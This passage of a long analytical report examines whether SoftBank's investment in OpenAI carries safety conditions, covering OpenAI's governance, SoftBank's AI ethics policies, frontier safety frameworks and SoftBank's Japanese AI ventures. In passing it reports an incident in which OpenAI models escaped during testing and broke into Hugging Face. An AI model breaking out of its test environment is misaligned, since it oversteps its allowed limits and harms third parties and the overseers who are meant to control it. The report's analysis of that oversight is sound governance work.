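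On 1 October, ten weeks after the disclosure, SoftBank Group paid the third $10 billion as planned. The simplest explanation is that the payment had no safety condition. If it had one, either the condition was too weak to cover the incident or SoftBank Group chose not to use it. OpenAI may also have satisfied SoftBank Group by pausing some training and announcing new safeguards in August.

### Who controls OpenAI

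Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that trains and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at that date, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors, including SoftBank Group, held the other 47%.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. That power stays the same however many ordinary shares the company issues, so SoftBank Group could not appoint a director even if it doubled its stake.

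OpenAI could not easily have completed this change over the objections of two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began reviewing its plans in October 2024. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in that state. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Both officials eventually agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the commitments as a condition of that decision, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the signed terms.

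The most important commitment requires OpenAI's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. If the board holds back a dangerous model, SoftBank Group has no proper grounds to complain that the directors ignored the effect on its $64.6 billion investment.

The commitments also preserve the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's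 board but may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in its Class N rights. If the two sides disagree about these terms, a San Francisco court decides.

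### How strong the committee is

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Kolter said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

Its independence is less certain. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, only two of whom are not also on the company's board. The second is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing such a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable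 level. His appointment adds expertise and a willingness to criticise, but the other nine directors still have to serve the mission on the Foundation's board while weighing shareholders' profits on the company's.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want rapid growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that lets it acquire more if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. At the recapitalisation, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would value it at about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. The 15-year horizon reduces the concern somewhat, because a disaster in year three would hurt the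 share price in year 15.

Not For Private Gain's update of September 2026 found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has any dedicated staff. It also noted that OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with a structure in which the nonprofit is supposed to have the final say on safety.

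Not For Private Gain later rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, citing the Hugging Face incident among others. That inference is weak, because directors who consider only the mission can still make mistakes. But the incident does expose a gap. The committee's clearest power is to stop releases, and the models escaped before any release, while OpenAI was testing them. The committee's remit includes model development, so it may also be able to stop a dangerous experiment, but confirming that would require the unpublished documents.

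### What an ordinary investor can do

The one direct power ordinary shareholders have over OpenAI's board is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They have no say in choosing replacements, since only the Foundation appoints directors.

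A two-thirds vote to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would be difficult to win. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation still has 26%, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal. SoftBank Group, with 13%, could join the Foundation to save a director whom other investors wanted to punish for caution, unless new share issues have cut the Foundation's stake below about 20%. SoftBank could equally vote for removal. The power to remove directors is not a safety condition, because shareholders can use it for any reason.

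Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. SoftBank Group owns well over that share, but it would have trouble winning, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Shareholders can also ask to inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, although private investors sometimes waive that right. SoftBank Group may therefore be able to learn more about OpenAI's safety decisions than the public can, even if its contract has no clause on the subject.

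SoftBank Group apparently has no seat on OpenAI's board. Particle News (2026) summarised other outlets' reports of 20 May that SoftBank insiders were uneasy about having neither a director nor an observer there. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it is consistent with OpenAI's structure page and later announcements. These list the directors as Taylor, Altman, Kolter, Christiano, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince, none of whom is a SoftBank executive. The lack of an observer is harder to check, because companies don't always announce observers.

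The commitments to the states do not prevent an investor from asking for more. The Foundation would have to approve any new share that could elect a director, but the California agreement does not require the Foundation's consent for a promise to run certain tests or report incidents.

Such a promise could also cover safety commitments that the law does not. OpenAI has two safety documents. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is its main plan for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the second weaker in several places. The Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology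 and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. It also calls for testing by outsiders. The newer document lacks the commitment to stop, and under it OpenAI "may" ask for outside input. An investor that had made OpenAI promise to follow the Preparedness Framework could enforce the stronger commitments itself.

### Cases near the boundary

The attorneys general's terms are the closest thing to a safety condition on SoftBank Group's investment. The two states would leave OpenAI's recapitalisation unopposed only if OpenAI made commitments about who would control its safety decisions, and OpenAI accepted. SoftBank Group would pay the full amount only if OpenAI recapitalised, so its full investment depended indirectly on those commitments.

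But SoftBank Group did not ask for the commitments. Under the published terms, once the recapitalisation was complete, OpenAI could have broken all of them and still received the full second payment. The commitments are safety conditions set by governments, and only the states can enforce them, so they should not be credited to SoftBank Group.

SoftBank Group's condition may still have affected the states' negotiations. OpenAI risked losing $20 billion if it missed the deadline, so it had a strong reason to give the attorneys general what they wanted. The attorneys general were under pressure not to block the financing of a large Californian employer. The critics at Not For Private Gain thought the result was much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than its old structure, in which profit came second to the mission in every decision and the nonprofit was to govern AGI itself. On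 their account, SoftBank Group's condition gave OpenAI a financial incentive to make a change that weakened the nonprofit overall, while the states preserved the nonprofit's authority over safety.

The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI governs commercial rights, though it is easy to mistake for a safety condition. Originally, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had developed AGI. The companies changed the terms in October 2025 so that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they reached human level. Its access to unreleased research would last until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft would also reportedly keep receiving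 about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

The clause depends on how capable a model is, so a reckless lab that built AGI would trigger it just as a careful one would. The original version had more to do with safety. It excluded AGI from a commercial partner's rights, which left the nonprofit free to decide not to sell it, but the 2025 version removed that protection.

The expert panel is still a useful precedent. OpenAI would have saved a fifth of its revenue by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have lost that money, so neither could be trusted to judge alone. A payment tied to a safety test would create the same conflict, because the lab would want to pass and the investor might want to keep its money or see the product released. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders decide a vague technical question that affected billions of dollars, which weakens the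 objection that safety is too hard to define for a contract. However, Transformer noted that they had left unclear how the panel would work and what definition of AGI it would use.

Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The number they can elect rises to a majority as the company passes certain dates and fundraising milestones. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

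An investor in Anthropic accepts this arrangement by buying shares, much as SoftBank Group accepted the Foundation's control of OpenAI. But the trustees' powers grow with time and money raised, regardless of the company's safety record, and no investor's payment depends on how the trustees use them. Because the trust is a safeguard in the company's own governing documents, it is not evidence of what any investor demanded. It may well protect the public better than a clause in an investment contract would, since an investor can always waive a clause, and trustees without shares have less reason to give way.

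### What silence in the press releases proves

The terms SoftBank Group published include no safety condition. SoftBank Group disclosed the recapitalisation condition because it could halve the deal, and it even disclosed a minor point, that a listing might bring payments forward. It would therefore very likely have disclosed a safety test that could stop a $10 billion payment. But it could easily have left a right to safety information out of a press release, because such a right would not change the price or the timing.

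The releases are good evidence against a safety condition on a large payment but almost no evidence against a right to safety information, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that a payment depended on safety, and a 90% chance that SoftBank Group would announce such a condition if it existed. Because the releases don't mention one, the reader should lower the 20% to about 2%. If the reader also thought there was a 50% chance of a right to safety information, but only a 10% chance that SoftBank Group would announce it, its absence from the releases should lower the 50% only to about 47%.

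SoftBank Group and OpenAI both talk about benefiting humanity, and disclosing a safety clause would have been an easy way to support that claim, so their silence lowers both estimates a little further. Neither company seems reluctant to talk about its mission, which makes it less likely that either kept a clause quiet for fear that other investors would see it as a threat to growth.

A fuller contract exists. *HOW WE DID IT*, an account by MoFo, the law firm that advised SoftBank on the 2025 deal, describes the convertible interest right, a specially designed instrument that set out the parties' "rights and restrictions". The unpublished restrictions could cover anything from selling the shares to sharing secrets with OpenAI's competitors.

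SoftBank Group's bond documents might contain more detail, because bond buyers usually receive a long offering memorandum about the issuer's business and risks. The public announcement, SoftBank's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-Denominated Senior Notes* (2026), covers the terms of the bonds themselves, such as interest of 7.625% to 8.5% on the dollar notes. The memorandum could describe SoftBank's rights in OpenAI, though lenders would mainly want to know whether SoftBank can sell or pledge its shares.

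A listing document from OpenAI would be the best source. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided on the timing. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The filing must name every shareholder with more than 5%, describe significant dealings with them and attach important contracts, which often include the agreement on investors' rights. Private investors' special rights usually end at a listing, so the public may not learn what safety rights SoftBank Group has, if any, until a few weeks before they end.

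## What SoftBank's AI ethics policies cover

SoftBank Group could address frontier risk through its own rules, even without a safety condition in its contracts. The group and its subsidiaries have published a good deal about responsible AI, mostly in AI ethics policies. These policies set out principles and review steps for the AI a company builds or uses, and cover matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The holding company, the phone company and LY Corporation each have their own rules, and no single policy binds the whole group.

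### The holding company

SoftBank Group created an AI Governance Working Group in April 2024, under its Group Risk and Compliance Committee. According to the *Responsible AI* page on its website, the Legal Unit has coordinated the work since fiscal 2025, emphasizing dialogue with group companies. The company describes its approach as "oversight and support that respect diversity and autonomy", which leaves the subsidiaries to write most of their own rules.

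The holding company's internal rules are more concrete. SoftBank Group has added statements on responsible AI to its code of conduct and trains all officers and employees on it. It has separate guidelines for people who develop AI, supply it or use it in business. Before staff develop or adopt an AI system internally, the Information Security Committee evaluates the project. That committee is a sensible choice for reviewing a chatbot that might leak confidential files, but judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes different expertise.

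SoftBank Group also assesses its group companies every year to monitor their AI risks and what they are doing about them. These assessments cover more companies than its other measures do, presumably including Arm and SB Energy. They would not include OpenAI, in which SoftBank Group is a minority shareholder. SoftBank Group does not explain what it asks in the assessments or what happens to a company that does badly.

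### SoftBank Corp. and LY Corporation

SoftBank Corp. has the most developed rules in the group. Its AI Ethics Policy took effect in July 2022 and was last revised on 31 July 2026. The policy has seven principles: keeping people at the centre, fairness, transparency and accountability, safety, privacy and security, education, and innovation. The safety principle commits SoftBank Corp. to assess the risks of AI, restrict its use where necessary and keep monitoring it after launch. It also aims for AI that does not threaten anyone's life, liberty, dignity or property. This is broad enough to include frontier risks such as an engineered pandemic, but the principle names no dangerous capability and no test, so what it covers in practice depends on the procedures that implement it.

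SoftBank Group counted 88 SoftBank Corp. group companies under the policy at the end of October 2025. The list attached to the 2026 revision has 80 affiliates, though mergers and sales of subsidiaries could explain the drop without any company having abandoned the policy. The list includes SB Intuitions and SB OAI Japan, the joint venture with OpenAI. SoftBank Corp.'s principles therefore apply when the venture sells OpenAI's products in Japan, but they don't govern how OpenAI trains its models. SoftBank Group Corp., Vision Fund 2 and Arm are not on the list.

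Tadashi Iida, SoftBank Corp.'s Chief AI Governance Officer, is responsible for the policy. He is also the company's chief risk officer and head of information security. SoftBank Corp.'s *AI Ethics and Governance* describes a system in which each department is responsible for the AI it uses and the IT Strategy Division monitors the departments. In April 2024, SoftBank Corp. set up an AI Ethics Committee of insiders and outside experts to review cases and give advice. The committee has limited independence because its chair, Kyoko Hoashi, is a senior director in the division that runs AI governance. If AI caused a serious incident, SoftBank Corp.'s president would lead an emergency headquarters.

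LY Corporation has its own Basic Policy on AI Ethics and has had an expert panel on the subject since 2021. In March 2025 it issued internal guidelines on reducing risks when staff develop, supply or use AI. All its officers and employees must take a twice-yearly course on the risks of generative AI and writing good prompts.

### How SoftBank Corp. reviews an AI project

SoftBank Corp. explained its procedures in a report under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023 to agree on good practice for developers of advanced AI. Companies take part voluntarily by answering a standard questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. SoftBank Corp.'s *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on 16 April 2025, and the company does not appear to have published a later one. A project goes through roughly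 these steps:

1. Staff rate the project's risk as prohibited, high, middle or low. They check it against the categories of the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others strictly, such as hiring. They also check whether it belongs to a sensitive sector in Japan: government, finance, energy, transport, telecommunications, broadcasting or healthcare. The number of users and the revenue count too, and staff must use projected figures instead of current ones.
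2. During planning, the team uses a checklist to identify possible risks and estimates how severe each would be.
3. Some projects undergo red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They put a fixed set of hostile questions to the model, run automated tests, and look for harmful answers, bias and breaches of privacy. Developers use the results to train the model further.
4. Before release, the team checks for security flaws, submits its checklists and meets specialists in data, law, intellectual property and AI ethics. Executives join the review if the project is high-risk. SoftBank Corp. does not release a commercial service that fails its quality standards.
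5. After release, the company reviews the service regularly, every few months if the risk is high.

SoftBank Corp. still uses the four risk levels. Its reviewers now also check whether a person can examine or change important decisions made by AI, and whether the team has defined the system's purpose and limits clearly enough to prevent misuse. An outside body has certified one service, TASUKI Annotation, under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The service prepares data to make generative AI more accurate. The certificate is evidence that SoftBank Corp. manages this service in an orderly way, but it is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

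This is a serious process for everyday AI, and reviewers can stop a launch. It is weaker on frontier risk because SoftBank Corp. rates a project by its use, sector and size, and the published criteria do not include the model's capabilities. Suppose a company gave fifty chemists free access to a model that could help design a nerve agent. With few users, no revenue and no sensitive sector, the project might get a lower rating than a phone company's chatbot with a million customers. An alert reviewer could still notice the danger, but checking for it is not part of the criteria.

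### Systemic risk, incidents and rewards

The questionnaire includes a question about how a company works with others to reduce risks, "in particular systemic risks". SoftBank Corp. replied that several departments review every AI project, that outside experts sit on its ethics committee, and that its Risk Management Committee, which includes the president, decides which risks matter most. The company did not define systemic risk or give an example.

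The G7's code of conduct, on which the questionnaire is based, is more specific. Under the code, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological and nuclear risks, to models that could carry out cyberattacks, and to models that could copy themselves or train other models. SoftBank Corp. discussed cyberattacks only as a threat to its own systems and did not mention the other dangers. Its models may have been too weak for these dangers to be realistic. If so, the company could have reported that with a supporting test result.

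SoftBank Corp. reported that it had not had any AI incidents. It has internal criteria for judging how serious an incident is, but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had no problems or had some that it did not consider serious enough to count. It also made the statement before SB OAI Japan launched and before it began selling services based on SB Intuitions' latest models.

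The company also confirmed that it had no programme to reward people who report risks, incidents or security flaws. Outsiders can report flaws to its security response team, and the company employs hackers to attack its own systems. Many technology companies pay for such reports to give people who find flaws a reason to disclose them rather than sell or ignore them.

In the last part of the questionnaire, on research and benefits to society, SoftBank Corp. wrote mostly about its ethics committee, staff training, mobile networks and data centres that run on renewable energy. It also listed some safety research, none of which concerns loss of control. Its researchers had presented a study of bias in language models at a workshop in 2024, and the company had worked with Japan's national language institute on a set of safety tests. Tests in Japanese are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous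 request in English may not refuse it in another language.

### What a frontier safety framework adds

A frontier safety framework starts from what a model can do. The general pattern comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before and during training where appropriate, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not keep them there, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

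OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a lab turns these promises into rules. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each area it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

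A system can therefore pass a frontier safety framework and fail an AI ethics policy, or the reverse. A biased hiring tool violates the fairness principle in SoftBank Corp.'s policy but falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, while a fair model could still help someone make a pathogen. SoftBank Corp.'s main decision comes before a service is released, but a very capable model can do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in demonstrated.

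A few weeks after that incident, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework and concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

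This is good evidence that a framework can meaningfully slow a lab's work, although OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident. It is weaker evidence that labs follow their frameworks exactly, because OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and some training continued under its strictest security rules. Whether that satisfied the requirement to halt development depends on whether the new safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged itself.

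### Which commitments SoftBank companies have signed

No SoftBank company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The four companies that joined in February 2025 were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). No SoftBank company is listed among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI either (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

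The most recent document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's term for AI and is unrelated to Son's definition. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. OpenAI signed it, but SoftBank Group did not.

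| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any SoftBank company | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Yes | No | No |
| Fastweb | No | Yes | No |

SoftBank's absence from the EU code proves little, because the code is for companies that supply models in Europe, and its safety chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models. The White House accord is also mainly for frontier labs, though Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, signed it.

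The Seoul commitments are a better comparison. Naver, a South Korean internet company that makes Korean-language models, signed them and is one of twelve companies with a published framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Samsung also signed but is not among the twelve, so a signature doesn't guarantee a framework. Still, Naver's example shows that an Asian company outside the small group of leading labs can write one.

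### Three decisions under the policies

This table shows how the rules apply to three decisions about a chatbot for SoftBank Corp.'s phone customers, the release of a language model by SB Intuitions, and a $10 billion payment to OpenAI through Vision Fund 2.

| Step | Chatbot | Language model | Payment to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp.'s AI Ethics Policy | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
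| Risk rating and checklists | Apply | Apply when the model becomes a service | Do not apply |
| Review by executives | If the risk is high | If the risk is high | Not under the AI rules |
| Red-teaming | Possible | Likely | Does not apply |
| SoftBank Group's review of internal AI | Only if SoftBank Group uses the chatbot | Only if SoftBank Group uses the model | Does not apply |
| SoftBank Group's annual assessment | Covers SoftBank Corp. | Covers SB Intuitions | Does not cover OpenAI |

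The chatbot gets the most scrutiny. Staff could well rate it as high-risk because it operates in telecommunications, one of the sensitive sectors, and may have millions of users. Specialists would examine how it handles customers' data, and SoftBank Corp.'s internal guidelines would normally require it to tell customers that they are talking to AI. If it gave customers false information about their bills, the regular reviews should reveal the problem. SoftBank Group has its own chatbot for employees' IT questions, and a new one of that kind would go to the Information Security Committee first.

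The policies are harder to apply to the language model. In April 2026, SoftBank Corp. (2026) announced that it would offer companies and local governments services based on SB Intuitions' Sarashina model from June. Government is a sensitive sector, so at least some of these services should go to executives for review. Testers would look for harmful or biased answers, and SB Intuitions publishes a description of the training and limits of each model it makes public. But SoftBank Corp. has not published a capability level at which it would stop a release. It also promises to monitor AI after launch, which is hard to do if SB Intuitions lets people download a model and run or alter it on their own computers.

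None of the published AI reviews covers the payment to OpenAI. SoftBank Corp.'s policy does not bind SoftBank Group or Vision Fund 2, and the Information Security Committee examines AI that SoftBank Group develops or adopts internally, not share purchases. The code of conduct applies to the people who approve the payment, but SoftBank Group has not explained what its statements on responsible AI would require of them. The remaining review is the ordinary investment process, in which the board approved the money and SoftBank Group monitors OpenAI's finances and governance.

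SoftBank Vision Fund's *Making responsible and ethical AI a priority* profiles four companies in the fund's portfolio but sets no conditions that a company must meet to receive money. One of the four, the Indian shopping site Meesho, found that its algorithm kept showing customers the same kinds of products, and changed it to give unknown sellers a chance.

If SoftBank Group wanted to use OpenAI's newest model to answer employees' questions, a committee would first have to evaluate the plan. No comparable AI review applies when the company gives OpenAI $10 billion to develop the next model. That money could help create a system capable of severe harm, which would be worse than a chatbot embarrassing SoftBank Group or exposing its files.

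### Whether the policies suit the companies

SoftBank Corp. has a good defence of its policy. It sells phone contracts, payment services and business software, and is most likely to cause harm through leaks, bias and false answers. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which excludes SB Intuitions' models. Rules for systems that can automate AI research would be of little use to SoftBank Corp., which has no such systems.

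Japanese law does not require more. The government's AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and allows officials to investigate serious cases and give advice, but it sets no penalties. SoftBank Corp. voluntarily answered the G7 questionnaire and obtained its ISO certificate. SoftBank Corp. says the government features the company's practices in the guidelines.

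The examples of Naver and Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, weaken this defence somewhat. Fastweb signed the EU code, though a company selling AI in Europe has legal reasons to do so that SoftBank Corp. may lack. Naver had no such reason to make the Seoul commitments. SoftBank Corp. could also write something much shorter than OpenAI's framework. METR's *Published company policies* offers a sample framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. A version for SB Intuitions could state how capable a model must become before the company tests whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and who would then decide whether to release it. Writing this would take little work, and the policy would be ready if the models improved quickly.

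SoftBank Group can hardly use the same defence, that frontier risk has little to do with its business, because it isn't a phone company. Its stated purpose is to realise ASI, and it has a stake in OpenAI. On its web page about responsible AI, it presents the code of conduct, the guidelines and the internal reviews as initiatives "to enable the active use of AI", and does not explain how anyone should build ASI safely.

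The mission also fits poorly with SoftBank Corp.'s principles. Under the first, people should use AI "only as a decision-making aid", whereas Son expects AI agents to make and act on their own decisions. The two don't formally contradict each other, because the policy doesn't bind SoftBank Group and SoftBank Corp. can revise it. But if Son's forecast comes true, any SoftBank companies that sell these agents will have to change the principle or ignore it.

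SoftBank Group can leave safety testing to OpenAI, which employs the experts and has a safety framework. But an investor that relies on a lab's framework still needs a way to notice when the lab breaks or weakens it. Labs revise these documents often. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its framework, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since September 2023. SoftBank Group could publish who reads OpenAI's safety reports and what they do if the commitments get weaker. It has not done so, though it may have an internal procedure.

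### The gift to university research

SoftBank Group's page on responsible AI also describes a $15.5 million gift from SoftBank Group and Arm to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, announced in May 2025. The gift supports the university's AI research partnership with Keio University in Tokyo, which is part of a programme that the Japanese and American governments announced in April 2024. The gift also pays for a fellowship for doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon and for undergraduate programmes.

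The gift is substantial for a university. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, it would pay for 155 student-years of research. SoftBank Group's investment in OpenAI is about 4,200 times as large, though the two are not fully comparable, because SoftBank Group hopes to profit from the investment and will not get the gift back. Still, one-thousandth of the amount invested in OpenAI would have provided $64.6 million for safety research, about four times the whole gift.

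SoftBank Group has not earmarked any of the money for safety. The partnership has four research areas: learning from several languages and kinds of data, AI for robots, "autonomous AI symbiosis with humans", and AI for the life sciences and scientific discovery. Work on languages, robots and scientific discovery mostly makes AI more capable. Research on symbiosis might include ways for people to keep control of autonomous systems, or it might focus on making household robots pleasant to live with. If the four areas received equal shares and all the symbiosis research counted as safety research, safety funding would be about $3.9 million, before subtracting the cost of the fellowships and undergraduate programmes.

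## SoftBank's AI ventures in Japan

SoftBank Group invests in OpenAI, and its companies in Japan also buy and resell OpenAI's products, train their own models, and own part of a state-backed AI developer. Each role gives them some choice over what to buy, sell or release, which an ordinary shareholder doesn't have. This makes it harder for SoftBank to argue that it only supplies money and that testing the models is up to OpenAI.

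### Buying and selling OpenAI's products

In February 2025, two months before the first payment under their $40 billion agreement, SoftBank and OpenAI announced "Cristal intelligence", a system of AI agents customised for a single business and connected to its data. SoftBank Group planned to spend $3 billion a year on using OpenAI's products across its companies (SoftBank Group, 2025). At that rate, it would take ten years to match what it paid for OpenAI shares under that agreement. SoftBank Corp. alone planned to automate over 100 million workflows. It is unclear how much SoftBank Group has spent since.

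The deal gives SoftBank companies priority access in Japan to OpenAI's most advanced models, so they have reason to want quick releases as customers as well as shareholders. A customer this large could also ask to see safety test results before it lets agents into its systems. In the announcement, the partners promised to keep confidential and personal information from communications out of training and to look into storing customers' data in Japan, but they made no promises about testing the models.

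The joint venture, SB OAI Japan, launched that November and changed the spelling of the product's name to "Crystal intelligence". OpenAI owns half of the venture. The other half belongs to a holding company, C Holdings, in which SoftBank Corp. has 51% and SoftBank Group 49%, giving them indirect stakes in the venture of 25.5% and 24.5% (SoftBank Group, 2025). The partners planned for SoftBank Corp. to consolidate the venture in its accounts. Consolidation normally implies control, but a partner with half the shares, as OpenAI has, can usually block big decisions.

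SoftBank Corp. is the first user of Crystal intelligence. The group's employees had made about 2.5 million custom versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks by the time of the launch. SoftBank Corp.'s *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026) describes the partners' February announcement that they would build Crystal intelligence on Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing a company's AI agents. SB OAI Japan would send engineers to work alongside each client's staff. At the time, SoftBank Corp. was still testing Frontier internally, and the partners aimed to start selling Crystal intelligence within 2026. They do not appear to have announced a general launch by early December.

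SoftBank Corp.'s AI business is growing. Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* covers the company's results for the six months to September 2026. Cloud and AI revenue includes much besides OpenAI's products, however.

### The patching service

The partners have moved faster in cybersecurity. In June 2026 they announced "Patching as a Service", which uses OpenAI's technology to look for flaws in a company's software and plan the repairs. Kageyama (2026) reports in *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* that Son compared AI-powered attacks to machine guns and older ones to rifle shots. Son wanted to protect the 3,000 most important companies behind airports, power systems and other infrastructure.

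SoftBank Corp. first tried the service on its own systems. It found 10,500 vulnerabilities in 700 internal systems, and 4,000 of those vulnerabilities needed fixing, according to SC Media's *SoftBank leverages OpenAI for AI-driven cybersecurity patching service* (2026). On 14 July, the company opened the service to 3,000 eligible companies, with about 1,000 people to deliver it (SoftBank Corp., 2026). Assessments for the first outside clients had found about 280 potential vulnerabilities per 10 million lines of code, a quarter of them high-risk. SoftBank Corp. did not publish how many were false alarms. One client, an unnamed trading company, received its report in two days, compared with about two months for its usual assessment.

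In June the service offered advice on repairs, and by July it was also writing patches, testing them in a simulated system and installing them. On 25 November SB OAI Japan added a check that tries to break into a client's websites, remote-access equipment and other internet-facing systems, according to TECH+'s *SB OAI Japan、OpenAI技術で「侵入できるか」を診断* (2026). The client gets the results within ten working days.

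A tool that finds a way into a power company's network would be just as useful to a criminal, so the seller of this service can act to reduce frontier risk. SB OAI Japan could refuse to examine a system for anyone who can't prove they own it. Restricting the service to selected infrastructure companies already keeps out most people who might misuse it, whether or not that was the purpose. SoftBank Corp. can also withhold a service that fails its own quality standards.

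OpenAI remains responsible for testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities. SoftBank Corp. and SB OAI Japan can only test how the model behaves in their product. If they thought a model was unsafe, they could keep it out of their own services in Japan, but OpenAI could still offer it to everyone else.

The American government can also cut off the supply of AI models. In the week before the June launch, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, according to The Standard's *SoftBank launches cybersecurity product based on OpenAI models*. A similar order covering OpenAI's cyber models could leave the patching service without the technology it depends on. Japanese companies therefore have a practical reason to want their own models, even weaker ones.

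### Sarashina

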